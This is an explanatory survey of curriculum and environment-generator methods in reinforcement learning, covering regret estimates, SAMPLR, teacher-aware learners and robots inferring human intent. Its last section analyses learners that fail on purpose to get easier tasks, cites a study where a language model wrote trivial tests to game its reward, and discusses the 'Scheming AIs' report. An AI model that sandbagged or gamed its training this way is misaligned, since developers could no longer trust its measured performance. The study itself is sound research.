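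Away from equilibrium, acting on a forecast can also make it wrong. A learner that expects apple levels will pick the apple, which raises its regret on banana levels. If the generator measured the new policy at once, it would switch to banana levels and the forecast would be wrong. The learner gains from its forecast only while the generator's scores lag behind the learner's behaviour.

Suppose the generator stores 50 apple levels and 50 banana levels and always replays the level with the highest score. The learner has been picking the banana, so each apple level has a stored score of 3 and each banana level a score of 0. A learner that forecasts apples and switches will be right on the next 50 levels and earn 150, while one that stays with the banana will earn nothing. Each replay after the switch resets one apple level's score to zero. After the fiftieth, every stored score is zero, although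 the learner's regret on banana levels is now 10. Once the generator replays a banana level because its score is old, that level goes to the top of the ranking. An adversary like PAIRED's would probably take longer to adjust, because it changes only through gradual weight updates.

The 150 is training reward, however, and the developers care about what the learner earns under the true frequencies. A learner that kept the equilibrium mix would earn

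(3/13) × 2.1 + (10/13) × 3.0 ≈ 2.79

compared with 3.0 for always choosing the banana. That is a modest price for a lower worst case, since always choosing the banana has a regret of 3 on apple levels. The replay learners in the experiment did far worse than 2.79, so most of their loss came from never settling down or from failing to get through the rooms.

A perfect understanding of the generator would not recover the missing 0.21 either, because the share of 10/13 depends only on the two payoffs and would be the same if apples were correct on 20% of levels in the world. The learner needs a sample from the world itself. The robust version of Prioritized Level Replay draws one when it scores new random levels before storing them, but it doesn't update the learner's weights on those levels. A learner whose memory lasted across levels could in principle count how often each fruit was correct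 on them, if it could tell which levels were new.

Unavoidable regret can also stop a curriculum from teaching anything else. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe a T-shaped maze where the goal is to the left or right and the learner cannot see which. The correct turn gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one −1. The learner can only guess, so its average reward is 0 and its regret is 1. Ordinary mazes in the same set give a reward of at most 0.9, so their regret never exceeds that. At equilibrium the generator produces only T-mazes, with the goal on each side half the time, even if the learner is still bad at ordinary mazes. A learner that knew the generator's objective would correctly expect another T-maze but still not know which way to turn.

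The ReMiDi algorithm deals with this in stages. Once the first generator and the learner have reached equilibrium, it fixes the learner's behaviour on every history that could arise in the levels chosen so far. It then trains a second generator on the remaining levels, and repeats the process. In experiments, learners trained this way kept improving after ordinary regret-based training had stalled.

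### SAMPLR: replacing what happens next

Naive grounding works for the fruit because the hidden fact matters only at the end. Ice affects the car throughout the drive, and a learner needs practice on it even if it is rare. If the developers sampled ice at its true frequency, the generator could no longer provide that practice.

Sample-Matched PLR, or SAMPLR, lets the generator choose the ice but changes the outcomes that the learner trains on. Jiang and colleagues call these altered outcomes fictitious transitions. In their driving game, each section of track may have black ice, on which the car can neither accelerate nor brake. At every step of a replayed track:

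1. A second simulator copies the exact position and motion of the car.
2. It redraws the ice on every section the car has not reached, using the true frequency of ice and the amount found on this track so far.
3. The learner chooses an action, and the second simulator works out the reward and the next state.
4. The learner trains on that reward and next state.

Ice rates in the true distribution average 1 in 16, or about 6%. If the car has crossed 20 sections and 8 were icy, Bayes' rule raises the expected rate for the rest of the track to (1 + 8)/(16 + 20) = 25%. The generator may have picked the track because it was icy, but the learner trains as though it had met the 8 icy sections by chance. It therefore learns to drive carefully after finding a lot of ice, but not on every track.

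Jiang and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for this altered training is also optimal under the true frequencies, after any history the curriculum produces. They trained learners for five million steps, tested them on longer tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits, and averaged the returns over ten runs.

| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomisation | Robust replay | Replay with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
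|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

At the true rates, SAMPLR did as well as naive grounding and clearly better than plain replay. At 40% ice, its average return was more than four times that of plain replay and about twice that of domain randomisation. The training procedure removed the effect of the generator's choices on the learner's expectations, so the learner did not have to represent the generator. SAMPLR is therefore an alternative to building a learner that does its own correcting for a selective teacher.

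The correction requires developers to know the true frequency of ice, or estimate it from samples, and to have a simulator that can start from any given state. In this experiment, they used a perfect copy of the game and calculated the probabilities exactly. A learned model of the game would introduce errors.

Correct frequencies may also not be enough if the curriculum changes what a clue means. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning*, describe a version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban with a hidden variable that determines both the colour of the box and the reward for pushing it to the goal. A yellow box pays 10 and a blue one costs 10, and the hidden variable favours blue three times in four. If a curriculum makes every box yellow to simplify the task, the colour no longer says anything about the reward. Pushing then earns

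¼ × 10 + ¾ × (−10) = −5

on average, so the learner stops pushing yellow boxes. When the researchers let several existing generators fix the colour, including Prioritized Level Replay and the learning-progress teacher ALP-GMM, the learners failed to learn to push yellow boxes to the goal, unlike learners trained on the original puzzle.

According to Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, a curriculum can safely change a variable if knowing about the change would not help predict later rewards once the learner's action and everything it can see are known. Moving the box closer to the goal meets this condition, but repainting it does not. To check the condition, developers need a diagram of which variables affect which others, but not the exact probabilities.

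Knowing about the generator would help here, even without knowing its aim. A learner that sees only a yellow box cannot tell whether it has been repainted. If the learner could tell, it would ignore the colour of repainted boxes and still trust the colour of ordinary ones.

### Nominal and effective objectives

Jiang and colleagues introduced the problem with a driver who becomes too cautious because a curriculum picks icy roads for practice. In the experiment, however, the learner encountered less ice under plain replay than under random sampling. They suggest this is because clear tracks are easier to drive and bring higher returns, and regret grows with the size of the returns.

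It therefore helps to distinguish what a generator's designers say it maximises (its nominal objective) from what its choices maximise in practice (its effective objective). A learner that reasoned from the nominal objective, expecting tracks where it could do much better, might well have predicted extra ice. The shift was towards less ice, and the learner would have made a better forecast by counting the icy sections.

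Either of the usual estimates of regret could have this effect. The learner cannot see the ice, so it predicts about the same return for clear and icy tracks. The return on a clear track is then higher than predicted, which raises the track's positive value loss. The learner's best past return is also likely to be higher on a clear track, which raises the track's Maximum Monte Carlo score.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found a similar mismatch in a simulation of robots that navigate with laser range sensors. They trained a robot with Prioritized Level Replay, then collected 2,500 levels, 250 in each of ten success-rate bands from 0 to 1. Maximum Monte Carlo scores did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that levels the robot had already mastered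 often got high scores. As a result, much of the training went to levels from which the robot had little left to learn.

The researchers suspect that the robot's predictions of its own return are to blame, and a simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that success pays 1 and failure 0, that the learner succeeds with probability p, and that it makes a single prediction v at the start. It does better than predicted only when it succeeds, and then by 1 − v. Its average positive value loss is therefore

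p(1 − v)

If its predictions are accurate, v equals p and the score is p(1 − p), which is learnability. If it cannot tell levels apart and predicts the same v for all of them, the score rises with the success rate. In the table, v is set to 0.5 on every level.

| Solvable level | Regret | Learnability, or positive value loss with accurate predictions | Positive value loss with v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
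| Never solved so far | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always solved | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

When the predictions are poor, the generator ranks the levels in the opposite order to true regret. The calculation above assumed exact regret, but the same reversal could happen in the fruit game. If the learner always picks the banana and has seen equal numbers of the two kinds of level, it predicts a return of 5. A banana level then returns 5 more than predicted, and an apple level returns less than predicted. A generator that used positive value loss would choose the banana level, so a learner that expected the generator to maximise regret would forecast the wrong fruit.

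The new quadruped benchmark offers a rough check on this explanation. Gilewicz and colleagues gave the network that predicts returns a scan of the terrain heights, so it could tell terrains apart. They ran the robust replay method with positive value loss as the score and again with learnability. In eight of ten comparisons across the five robots, success rates differed by less than three percentage points. In the other two, both on structured terrains, learnability did better by 8.2 points on Barkour and 5.2 points on Spot. The small differences fit the idea that the two scores agree when predictions are good, although the benchmark did not test how accurate the predictions were.

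Because these scores depend on the learner's predictions, a generator's effective objective can also drift while its code stays the same. In the most complex Kinetix tasks, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that the learner's predictions became much worse at ranking outcomes as training went on. When they limited the size of the learner's weights and had it predict a distribution over possible returns instead of a single number, the predictions stayed more accurate and the learner solved more tasks, with no change to the curriculum rule. A model of the generator's objective fitted early in training might therefore fail later.

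### Scores that replaced the old estimates

Rutherford and colleagues also tested a score much closer to true regret. They restricted the generator to levels known to be solvable and scored each one by the learner's failure rate. This worked well, which suggests that the problem was the estimates, not the idea of maximising regret. But developers seldom know in advance which levels are solvable, and without that restriction the same score favoured impossible levels.

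Sampling for Learnability measures success rates directly. In its default form, it tries the current learner on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and draws half of each training batch from them and the other half at random. It repeats the search after 50 updates. The method beat Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL in robot navigation. In ordinary mazes, it did better on each learner's worst levels, though most methods scored about the same on hand-designed tests. Its nominal and effective objectives are close because the generator uses the learner's actual successes and failures to compute the quantity it is supposed to maximise.

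Choosing levels by learnability can either preserve or distort the frequency of a hidden fact, depending on the learner. In the fruit game, a learner that always reaches the last room succeeds with probability p on apple levels and 1 − p on banana levels. Both give a learnability of p(1 − p), so the generator favours neither fruit and the true 70% is preserved. But if the learner reaches the last room only half the time and always picks the banana, apple levels have a learnability of 0 and banana levels 0.25, so the curriculum shifts towards bananas. Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure.

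*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the generator may also pass over the hardest useful levels, because learnability is zero on levels the learner has never solved.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* offers a recent alternative that returns to estimating regret. Its score, Maximised Negative Advantage, is high when an attempt went worse than it could have. Suppose the learner's predicted return rises to 0.8 when it picks up a key, then falls to 0.1 as it wanders away from the door. Ignoring discounting, the score is the drop from the highest prediction to the last, or 0.7. Positive value loss is instead high when the learner does better than it predicted.

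The two older estimates did very badly in the paper's key-and-door mazes, and learnability also did poorly there. Prioritized Level Replay with the new score was the best of the methods that choose among random levels. Its effective objective is probably closer to regret, but still differs greatly from it on valuable levels that the learner could solve but never has. True regret is highest on those levels, while the safeguard against impossible mazes sets their new score to zero. A learner that expected its generator to maximise regret would forecast those levels.

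## Learners built to take the teacher's intention into account

None of the learners described so far had a built-in model of what its generator was optimising. In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) wrote such a model into a learner by hand and measured how much faster it learned. Their tasks are single training examples instead of mazes or terrains, and the teacher that selects them already knows the weights the learner should end up with. The learner uses the task it has just received to infer the teacher's goal, rather than using the goal to predict the next task.

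### The teacher and its two kinds of learner

Call the learner's weights w and the target weights w\*. Each round has four steps:

1. The teacher receives 20 random examples, which it cannot alter.
2. The learner reports its current output on each of them.
3. The teacher estimates how much closer one ordinary training step on each example would bring the learner to the target, and picks the best example.
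4. The learner updates its weights.

An ordinary training step is w − ηg. Here g is the gradient, the direction in which the learner's error on the example rises fastest, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The squared distance to the target then falls by

T(x) = 2η(w − w\*)·g − η²‖g‖²

The first term is large for examples that push the learner towards the target, and the second penalizes examples that would move it too far. The teacher never sees the learner's weights w and may describe the examples with different features from the learner's, so it estimates (w − w\*)·g as the learner's loss on the example minus the loss the target weights would give.

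The naive learner takes the ordinary step and treats the example as if it had come up by chance. The aware learner also asks which target would have made the teacher's choice likely. It assumes that a teacher aiming for target v picks example x with probability

q(x | v) = exp(βT_v(x)) / Σ exp(βT_v(x′))

where the sum runs over the batch. This is the softmax of the learning-curve teachers again, with β in place of the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the teacher picks at random, and at high β it nearly always picks the most useful example. Raising the probability of the observed choice adds a term to the update:

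w_new = w − ηg_chosen − 2βη²(g_chosen − ḡ)

Here ḡ is the average gradient over the batch, weighted by q. Whatever the chosen example has in common with the others cancels out, and the learner moves further in the direction that distinguishes the chosen example. In effect, the learner fits that example more closely and moves away from fitting the examples the teacher didn't choose.

### How an unchosen example carries information

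Suppose a learner is working out how much two toppings add to the price of a pizza, starting from an estimate of 0 for each. It has narrowed the possibilities to two candidates. Mushrooms add 1 in both, but olives add 0 in one and 1 in the other. The teacher can reveal the extra cost of one of three pizzas, and reveals that a pizza with only mushrooms costs 1 extra. This fits both candidates equally well, so the naive learner has no reason to prefer either.

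The aware learner considers what the teacher could have shown instead. The table gives the teacher's score T for each pizza and the probability that the teacher chooses it at β = 1. The loss is squared error, and η = 0.5.

| Pizza | Score if olives add 0 | Chance of choice | Score if olives add 1 | Chance of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Olives | 0 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
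| Both | 0.50 | 0.35 | 2.00 | 0.64 |

If olives cost extra, the pizza with both toppings would have taught the learner much more, so the teacher would probably have shown it. With equal prior odds, the belief that olives are free rises to

0.44 / (0.44 + 0.18) ≈ 0.71

The size and even the direction of the shift depend on what the learner assumes about the teacher.

| Assumption about the teacher | Belief that olives are free |
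|---|---|
| Picks at random | 0.50 |
| Tends to pick the most useful pizza (β = 1) | 0.71 |
| Nearly always picks the most useful pizza (β = 5) | over 0.99 |
| Tends to pick the least useful pizza (β = −1) | 0.34 |
| Equally likely to be random or to follow β = 1 | 0.60 |
| Follows β = 1 but could not show the pizza with both toppings | 0.58 |

People draw inferences of this kind from ordinary teaching. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compares two sets of examples that could illustrate the even numbers: {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202}. Random draws with replacement would produce either set equally often. But a pupil who saw the first would probably conclude that the concept was "the number 2", so a helpful teacher would choose the second.

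### Measured gains, and what may explain them

Yuan and colleagues compared the two learners on regression, image classification, equation simplification and inverse reinforcement learning (working out rewards from demonstrated moves). In the image tasks, the learner trained only the last layer of a network, using features from an already trained network. In the inverse reinforcement learning task, the teacher picked moves on an 8-by-8 map to convey the hidden reward of each square. Two further baselines learned without a teacher, one from a random example in each batch and the other from the average of the whole batch. They ran every method with 20 random seeds.

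The two baselines did about equally well. The teacher's choices gave the naive learner a noticeable but limited advantage over them, while the aware learner did significantly better than all three. On most tasks, the aware learner converged within 2,000 steps, by which point the naive learner had made only limited progress. It kept an advantage even when it compared the chosen example with a single unchosen one.

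Yuan and colleagues attribute the gain to information in the teacher's choice. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the synthetic regression task the choice contained nothing new. The aware learner receives the correct answers for all 20 examples, and in this task the answers are exact. Its error r on an example is therefore exactly the difference between its own output and the target's, and the teacher's score becomes

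T(x) = r²(2η − η²‖x‖²)

The learner can calculate every part of this itself, so it could predict the choice without knowing the target. Likewise, a learner that saw all three pizza prices would have nothing left to infer. The gain on that task must therefore come from how the extra term changes the updates.

The aware learner may simply take bigger steps. Compared with the ordinary step, the formula multiplies the gradient difference by 2βη, or 2 in one image task and 120 in a synthetic classification task. The difference itself is small when the learner strongly expected the choice. But all methods used the same learning rate of 0.001, so a naive learner with a higher rate might have closed some of the gap.

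The learner has more to infer from the teacher's choices in the other tasks. A class label does not reveal the target's exact output, so the teacher's choice can provide further information. In the reward maps, the batch consisted of random moves, both good and bad, so the teacher's choice among them helps show which moves lead to high rewards.

### Adversarial, human and random teachers

Yuan and colleagues also tried an adversarial teacher, which gave correct answers but always picked the least useful example. The naive learner barely improved. The aware learner used a negative β, which reverses the sign of the extra term, and kept learning steadily. The researchers set the sign themselves, so the experiment shows that a learner can exploit an adversarial selection rule it knows about, but it did not test whether the learner could detect one.

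One experiment used 20 university students as teachers and simplified the task to 5-by-5 maps with good, bad and neutral squares. At each step the student saw ten arrows, each showing a move from one square, and picked the one that seemed most helpful given the learner's current beliefs. Every student taught both kinds of learner on five maps. On all five, the aware learner's final estimates were closer to the true rewards and it earned more, even though it modelled its teacher as an algorithm rather than a person. It did worse with the students than with the algorithm as its teacher.

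In a control experiment with a random teacher, the aware learner lost its advantage over the naive one. Its results also varied much more, because it treated accidental choices as deliberate. In the pizza example, a random teacher shows the mushrooms a third of the time whatever olives cost. A learner that assumed β = 5 would become almost certain that olives were free, even if they weren't. The aware learner's larger steps were therefore not enough to produce the gain, at least on these maps.

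### What the theorem guarantees

Yuan and colleagues prove that the aware learner makes at least as much progress in a round as the naive learner would from the same starting point. The proof requires that:

- the learner's own model, after the ordinary step, also ranks the chosen example first;
- no gradient in the batch exceeds a fixed size;
- the difference between a step on the chosen example and a step on the runner-up points towards the target, meaning that the two directions form an acute angle;
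- β is large enough.

The last condition makes the guarantee weaker than it looks. As β grows, the learner becomes almost certain that the teacher would pick this example, so it learns almost nothing from the observed choice and the extra term shrinks towards zero. The theorem therefore shows only that a sufficiently small correction in a good direction does no harm. In the experiments, the researchers chose a β that made the learner confident but not certain.

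A second result extends the guarantee to a whole training run. It also requires that losses and gradients vary smoothly enough between examples, and that each batch contain something close to every example in the full dataset. In addition, a learner that starts a round closer to the target than another must still be closer after each has received its best example. Under these conditions, the aware learner converges no more slowly than the naive one, up to a small error.

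### When the learner asks the questions

The learner in *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2018) is a bandit that chooses which arm to try, whereas the learner of Yuan and colleagues does not choose its examples. The teacher chooses only the answer, 1 or 0. For example, a search program shows a word to a user who has a target word in mind, and the user answers whether the word shown is relevant.

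A teacher that plans ahead may give an answer that is literally false. In one example with ten arms, the learner first tries the sixth, which has a true reward probability of 0.06, so an honest answer would almost certainly be 0. The planning teacher answers 1 because this makes the learner more likely to next try an arm near the best ones.

A learner that knows the teacher's intention can get more out of each answer. For example, there may be two unrelated arms and a teacher that always sends the learner towards the better one. A naive learner has to try both arms several times, while an aware learner needs only one question, because a 1 means "stay here" and a 0 means "try the other one".

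Peltola and colleagues simulated searches for a target among 100 words, with 30 questions per search and 100 repetitions. Even the naive learner did better with a teacher that planned its answers, and a learner that expected this planning did markedly better still. But when the answers reflected only each word's relevance, the learner that expected planning did much worse than the naive one.

Their remedy was a learner that considers both possibilities:

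P(answer) = (1 − α) · P_naive(answer) + α · P_planning(answer)

The mixed learner starts without assuming a value for α, the weight on planning, and updates its estimate along with its beliefs about the words. It performed about as well as a learner that had the right model of its teacher from the start, whichever teacher it faced. In a small study, ten people answered up to 15 questions for each of 20 target words, and the mixed learner earned significantly more than the naive one after 12 questions.

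A learner usually needs to see many of the teacher's choices to learn α. In the pizza example, suppose the teacher is equally likely to be purposeful, with β = 1, or random. A purposeful teacher shows the mushrooms with an average probability of 0.31 across the two candidates, compared with 0.33 for a random teacher. Seeing that choice only lowers the probability that the teacher is purposeful from 0.50 to 0.48.

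### Which mistake costs more

A learner that can't tell whether it has a real teacher could err either way, by reading intention into ordinary behaviour or by missing it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that the first mistake is at least as costly. They consider a robot that learns a person's objective by watching. A literal person simply pursues the objective, while a pedagogic person acts so as to inform a literal robot. A literal robot expects the first kind of person and a pedagogic robot the second. If U(person, robot) is the payoff that the two share, then

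U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best possible match for the person it expects. The middle step holds because the pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal person does. The proof does not depend on the task.

In one illustration, a robot watches a person to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot starts from even odds and sees the person take the pavement, it gives a probability of 1/3 that grass is allowed if it assumes the person is literal, and 0 if it assumes the person is pedagogic. But a literal person takes the pavement half the time when grass is allowed, and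 a robot that assumes the person is pedagogic then becomes certain, wrongly, that grass is forbidden.

Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people whom Ho and colleagues had asked to walk through small grid worlds. Some knew that another person would learn from their path. Each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous, and the robot had to identify the right one of eight possible sets of rewards. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people did worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, when people were teaching, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one, though the difference was not significant.

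Part of the reason is that people who mean to teach don't always teach the way the model predicts. The pedagogic model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When the researchers simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But this explains a drop of only about ten percentage points, which was too small to put the pedagogic robot behind the literal one, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

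Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people did not help, and Milli and Dragan show that a model that predicts behaviour better can even be worse for inferring goals. In an invented set of nine observations, one model gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that another does, a total advantage of 1.39 nats. But when the models are used to infer goals from behaviour, the first gives the true goals a joint probability of 0.125, while the second gives them 0.148. Predicting a teacher's choices with low log loss therefore does not guarantee that a learner will identify the teacher's target.

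Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pedagogic reading. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. At one point, placing a block at the side suits both shapes, while placing it on top suits only the second. If b is the robot's prior probability for the first shape, a literal robot that sees a side placement can raise it to at most

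2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.25 the limit is 0.40, so the robot builds the second shape whatever the person does. A pedagogic robot can exceed the limit, because a person who wanted the second shape could have shown that by placing the block on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this keeps the robot responsive to the person even if its model of people is inaccurate. Their proof covers only games in which a single action can identify the goal, so it does not overturn the earlier ranking. But it does show a drawback of literal reading, which matters most when the robot starts with a strong wrong belief.

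It is less clear how accurate a model of the teacher needs to be. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward. But under further assumptions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, and in the paper's experiments reward inference improved steadily as the model became more accurate.

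A learner can also be wrong about which options the teacher had. In the pizza example, if the shop could not make the pizza with both toppings, the learner's belief should have been 0.58 instead of 0.71. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes an extreme case in which the robot believes that the person gave the worst possible feedback for the true reward, so it updates strongly towards the opposite of the truth.

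### Teachers that model their learners

Adaptation can also help when only the teacher does the modelling. In *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Grislain et al., 2023), a teacher infers a learner's goal and field of view before choosing a demonstration. *A Computational Model of Teacher-Student Co-Adaptation* (Balzan, Santos et al., 2025) simulates a guessing game in which a teacher helps three groups of 30 students identify a target from 15 yes-or-no features. Each student cannot see five of the features. The teacher knows the target but has to learn what each group can see, and the students can ask about features the teacher left out. The students update their beliefs using a feature's value and don't consider why the teacher mentioned it.

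Over 100 runs, an adapting teacher with questioning students needed an average of 10.03 steps per target at the start and 9.12 after 40 targets. With student questions alone, the average at that later point was 10.07. Without student questions, the experienced adaptive teacher brought 91% of students to the right answer. It succeeded with 99% of students who shared their group's most common blind spots but only 14% of the rest. The questions made up for the teacher's mistaken picture of individual students, and no student needed a model of the teacher.

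### What carries over to environment generators

Yuan and colleagues supplied nearly all of the aware learner's model of its teacher. They built in the scoring formula, the softmax and the assumption that the teacher expects a naive learner, and they tuned β for each task. The learner had to infer only the target. The results show how useful such a model is to a learner that has one, but not whether training would produce one unprompted.

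Another reason these learners can learn from their teacher's choices is that the choices depend on the answer. Most environment generators have no access to the answer. Prioritized Level Replay ranks levels by the learner's prediction errors, so a learner could infer from the ranking where its predictions had been poor, but not how to solve the level. PAIRED's adversary gets some outside information from the antagonist, but only enough to suggest that a level has a solution. The Craftax teacher of Pappalardo and colleagues comes closer, since its choices could reveal its chosen target, though not how to reach it.

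A teacher with a definite target may still have few ways to signal it. In *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (2026), a learner can absorb a concept only after its prerequisites, so each lesson must be one the learner is ready for and also provide evidence of the target. If only one lesson is possible at some stage, the learner can infer nothing about the target from the teacher's choice of it.

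The aware learner also needs to know what the teacher did not choose. Yuan and colleagues gave it at least one unchosen example from every batch. Sampling for Learnability does not tell its learner which levels it rejected. Even if it did, a learner whose memory resets after each level could not compare the rejected levels with the ones it trains on.

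## When a learner gains by influencing its future tasks

A learner that can predict how its generator will respond to its results can choose the results that bring the response it prefers. For example, a pupil who knows that full marks lead to harder homework may leave one answer blank. A reaction model is enough for this, since the pupil only needs to know what follows full marks. But the training algorithm must also reward the learner for what happens on later tasks, and most of the training described so far does not.

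### How far credit reaches

Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if a high return followed it. Developers decide which future rewards the return includes, and in most curricula it includes only those up to the end of the level. Suppose a learner fails a level on purpose and gets an easier one next. The failure scores 0, and the later success counts only towards the actions taken on the later level. Training therefore makes the deliberate failure less likely, however much it raised the later score.

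*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit the developers call an episode, such as one game of chess. The incentivised episode is the stretch of time over which training penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. The two can differ. In the report's example, an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. If each day is an episode, a basic policy gradient method, which adjusts the probability of each action according to the return that followed, learns to take the 1 point. Within a given day, taking the point always yields the higher total, 11 rather than 10 after a generous day and 1 rather than 0 after a selfish one. No update credits the agent for the 10 points that its generosity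 adds to the next day's total.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this. An agent trained on the sum of its rewards has an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode. Training it only on the reward for the current step removes the incentive to control later ones. They demonstrated this with a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model that wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned reward for being valid and correct, even if they covered very little of the problem. When ordinary reinforcement learning summed the rewards of both steps, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, which made its next task trivial. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better, held-out tests. When each step's reward depended only on that step and on an overseer's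 judgement of its future usefulness, the model's measured reward was lower but its code was much better.

This is a clear and simple case of a learner making its own next task easier, since both steps fell within one episode and the model wrote the tests itself. With a curriculum, the learner could influence its next task only through the generator's response to its results.

### When failing on purpose pays

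Whether such influence is worth having depends on the generator. Suppose a learner earns 1 for each level it solves and solves 95% of easy levels when it tries. The first generator sets a hard level after every success and an easy one after every failure, and the learner solves 40% of hard levels. If it always tries, which can be called honest play, 39% of its levels are easy in the long run and 61% are hard. Its average reward is

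0.39 × 0.95 + 0.61 × 0.40 ≈ 0.61

If the learner fails every hard level on purpose, it gets easy levels 51% of the time but averages a reward of only 0.49. With solve rates p on easy levels and q on hard ones, honest play averages p/(1 + p − q) and deliberate failure averages p/(1 + p), so honest play is better at any difficulty of the hard levels that leaves q above zero. A success on a hard level earns a reward of 1 immediately, while dropping to an easy level adds only about 0.35 in later reward.

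The second generator sets easy levels until the learner has solved five in a row. It then sets 20 hard levels, of which the learner solves 10%, and starts again. An honest learner needs an average of 5.85 easy levels to get five successes in a row, and solves 5.55 of them in total. It then solves 2 of the 20 hard levels, so it averages

(5.55 + 2) / (5.85 + 20) ≈ 0.29

A learner that fails on purpose after every four straight successes never gets a hard level. It averages 4.33 successes in every 5.55 levels, a success rate of 0.78.

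The difference comes from how long the generator remembers. Under the first generator, a result affects only the choice of the next level. Under the second, the fifth success commits the learner to 20 hard levels, each worth 0.10 instead of 0.78. Giving up one success costs 1, so if the hard stretch lasts H levels, deliberate failure pays when

H × (0.78 − 0.10) > 1

A hard stretch of two levels is already enough. The lower solve rate doesn't explain the difference, because if the learner solved only 10% of the first generator's hard levels, honest play would still do better there, by 0.51 to 0.49.

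To exploit the second generator fully, the learner needs both credit across levels and a memory of its recent results. The table shows the best average reward it can reach with each combination.

| Second generator | No memory of earlier levels | Memory of earlier levels |
|---|---|---|
| Credit stops at the end of each level | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Credit extends over all later levels | 0.40 | 0.78 |

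A learner without memory can't tell which success would be the fifth, so its best strategy is to fail easy levels at random, solving just over half of them. The return has to cover only three levels, the fifth and the next two, for deliberate failure to beat honest play, by 1.90 to 1.24. If it covers only the fifth level and the next one, honest play is still better, by 1.09 to 0.95.

These figures assume that practice doesn't help. In a real curriculum, the hard levels are meant to teach something. If practice raised the learner's solve rate on them above 73%, honest play would become the better policy. A learner whose credit extends over 25 levels would never learn this if the improvement took thousands of levels.

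### An experiment on influencing future inputs

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests of whether a training method teaches a system to change its own future inputs. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as if the incentive were absent, and revealed if the learner would learn to act on it with enough training.

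One test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The table gives its reward.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The discount factor γ is zero, so only the current reward should matter and the agent should defect. It passes the test if it defects and fails if it mostly cooperates, because cooperation means training has taught it to give up current reward to improve its future inputs.

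A basic policy gradient method almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts the learning rates. Each agent still learned only from its current reward, but the agents often cooperated when the population was large and T was small.

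One reason is that selection works on a longer timescale than the learning inside each agent. An agent that tends to cooperate gets better inputs later, scores well and is copied. But population-based training failed the test even when T was 1, so the longer timescale cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperation because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, and is now benefiting from that.

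They found each of these failures in a different method. When they replaced population-based training with an outer policy gradient method that maximised total reward over the last T steps, cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. For the correlation, they used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, here by averaging the rewards that came with it. It had no outer loop and ignored future reward, but in 10 of 30 runs the agent came to cooperate most of the time. Defecting gives a reward of 0.5 only after cooperation. When the agent defects repeatedly, each defection after the first gives −0.5, so the average for defecting falls towards the average for cooperating. But the result depended on a starting state of cooperation and an invented first memory of a defection that earned −0.5. Without them, the agent always learned to defect.

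A second test used prediction instead of reinforcement learning. The system had to predict two random numbers, each with a mean of zero, so its best forecast was zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one removed the variation in the other at the next step. A forecast just over 0.5 added about 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step and lowered the error later. Ordinary training again passed the test, and population-based training often failed it.

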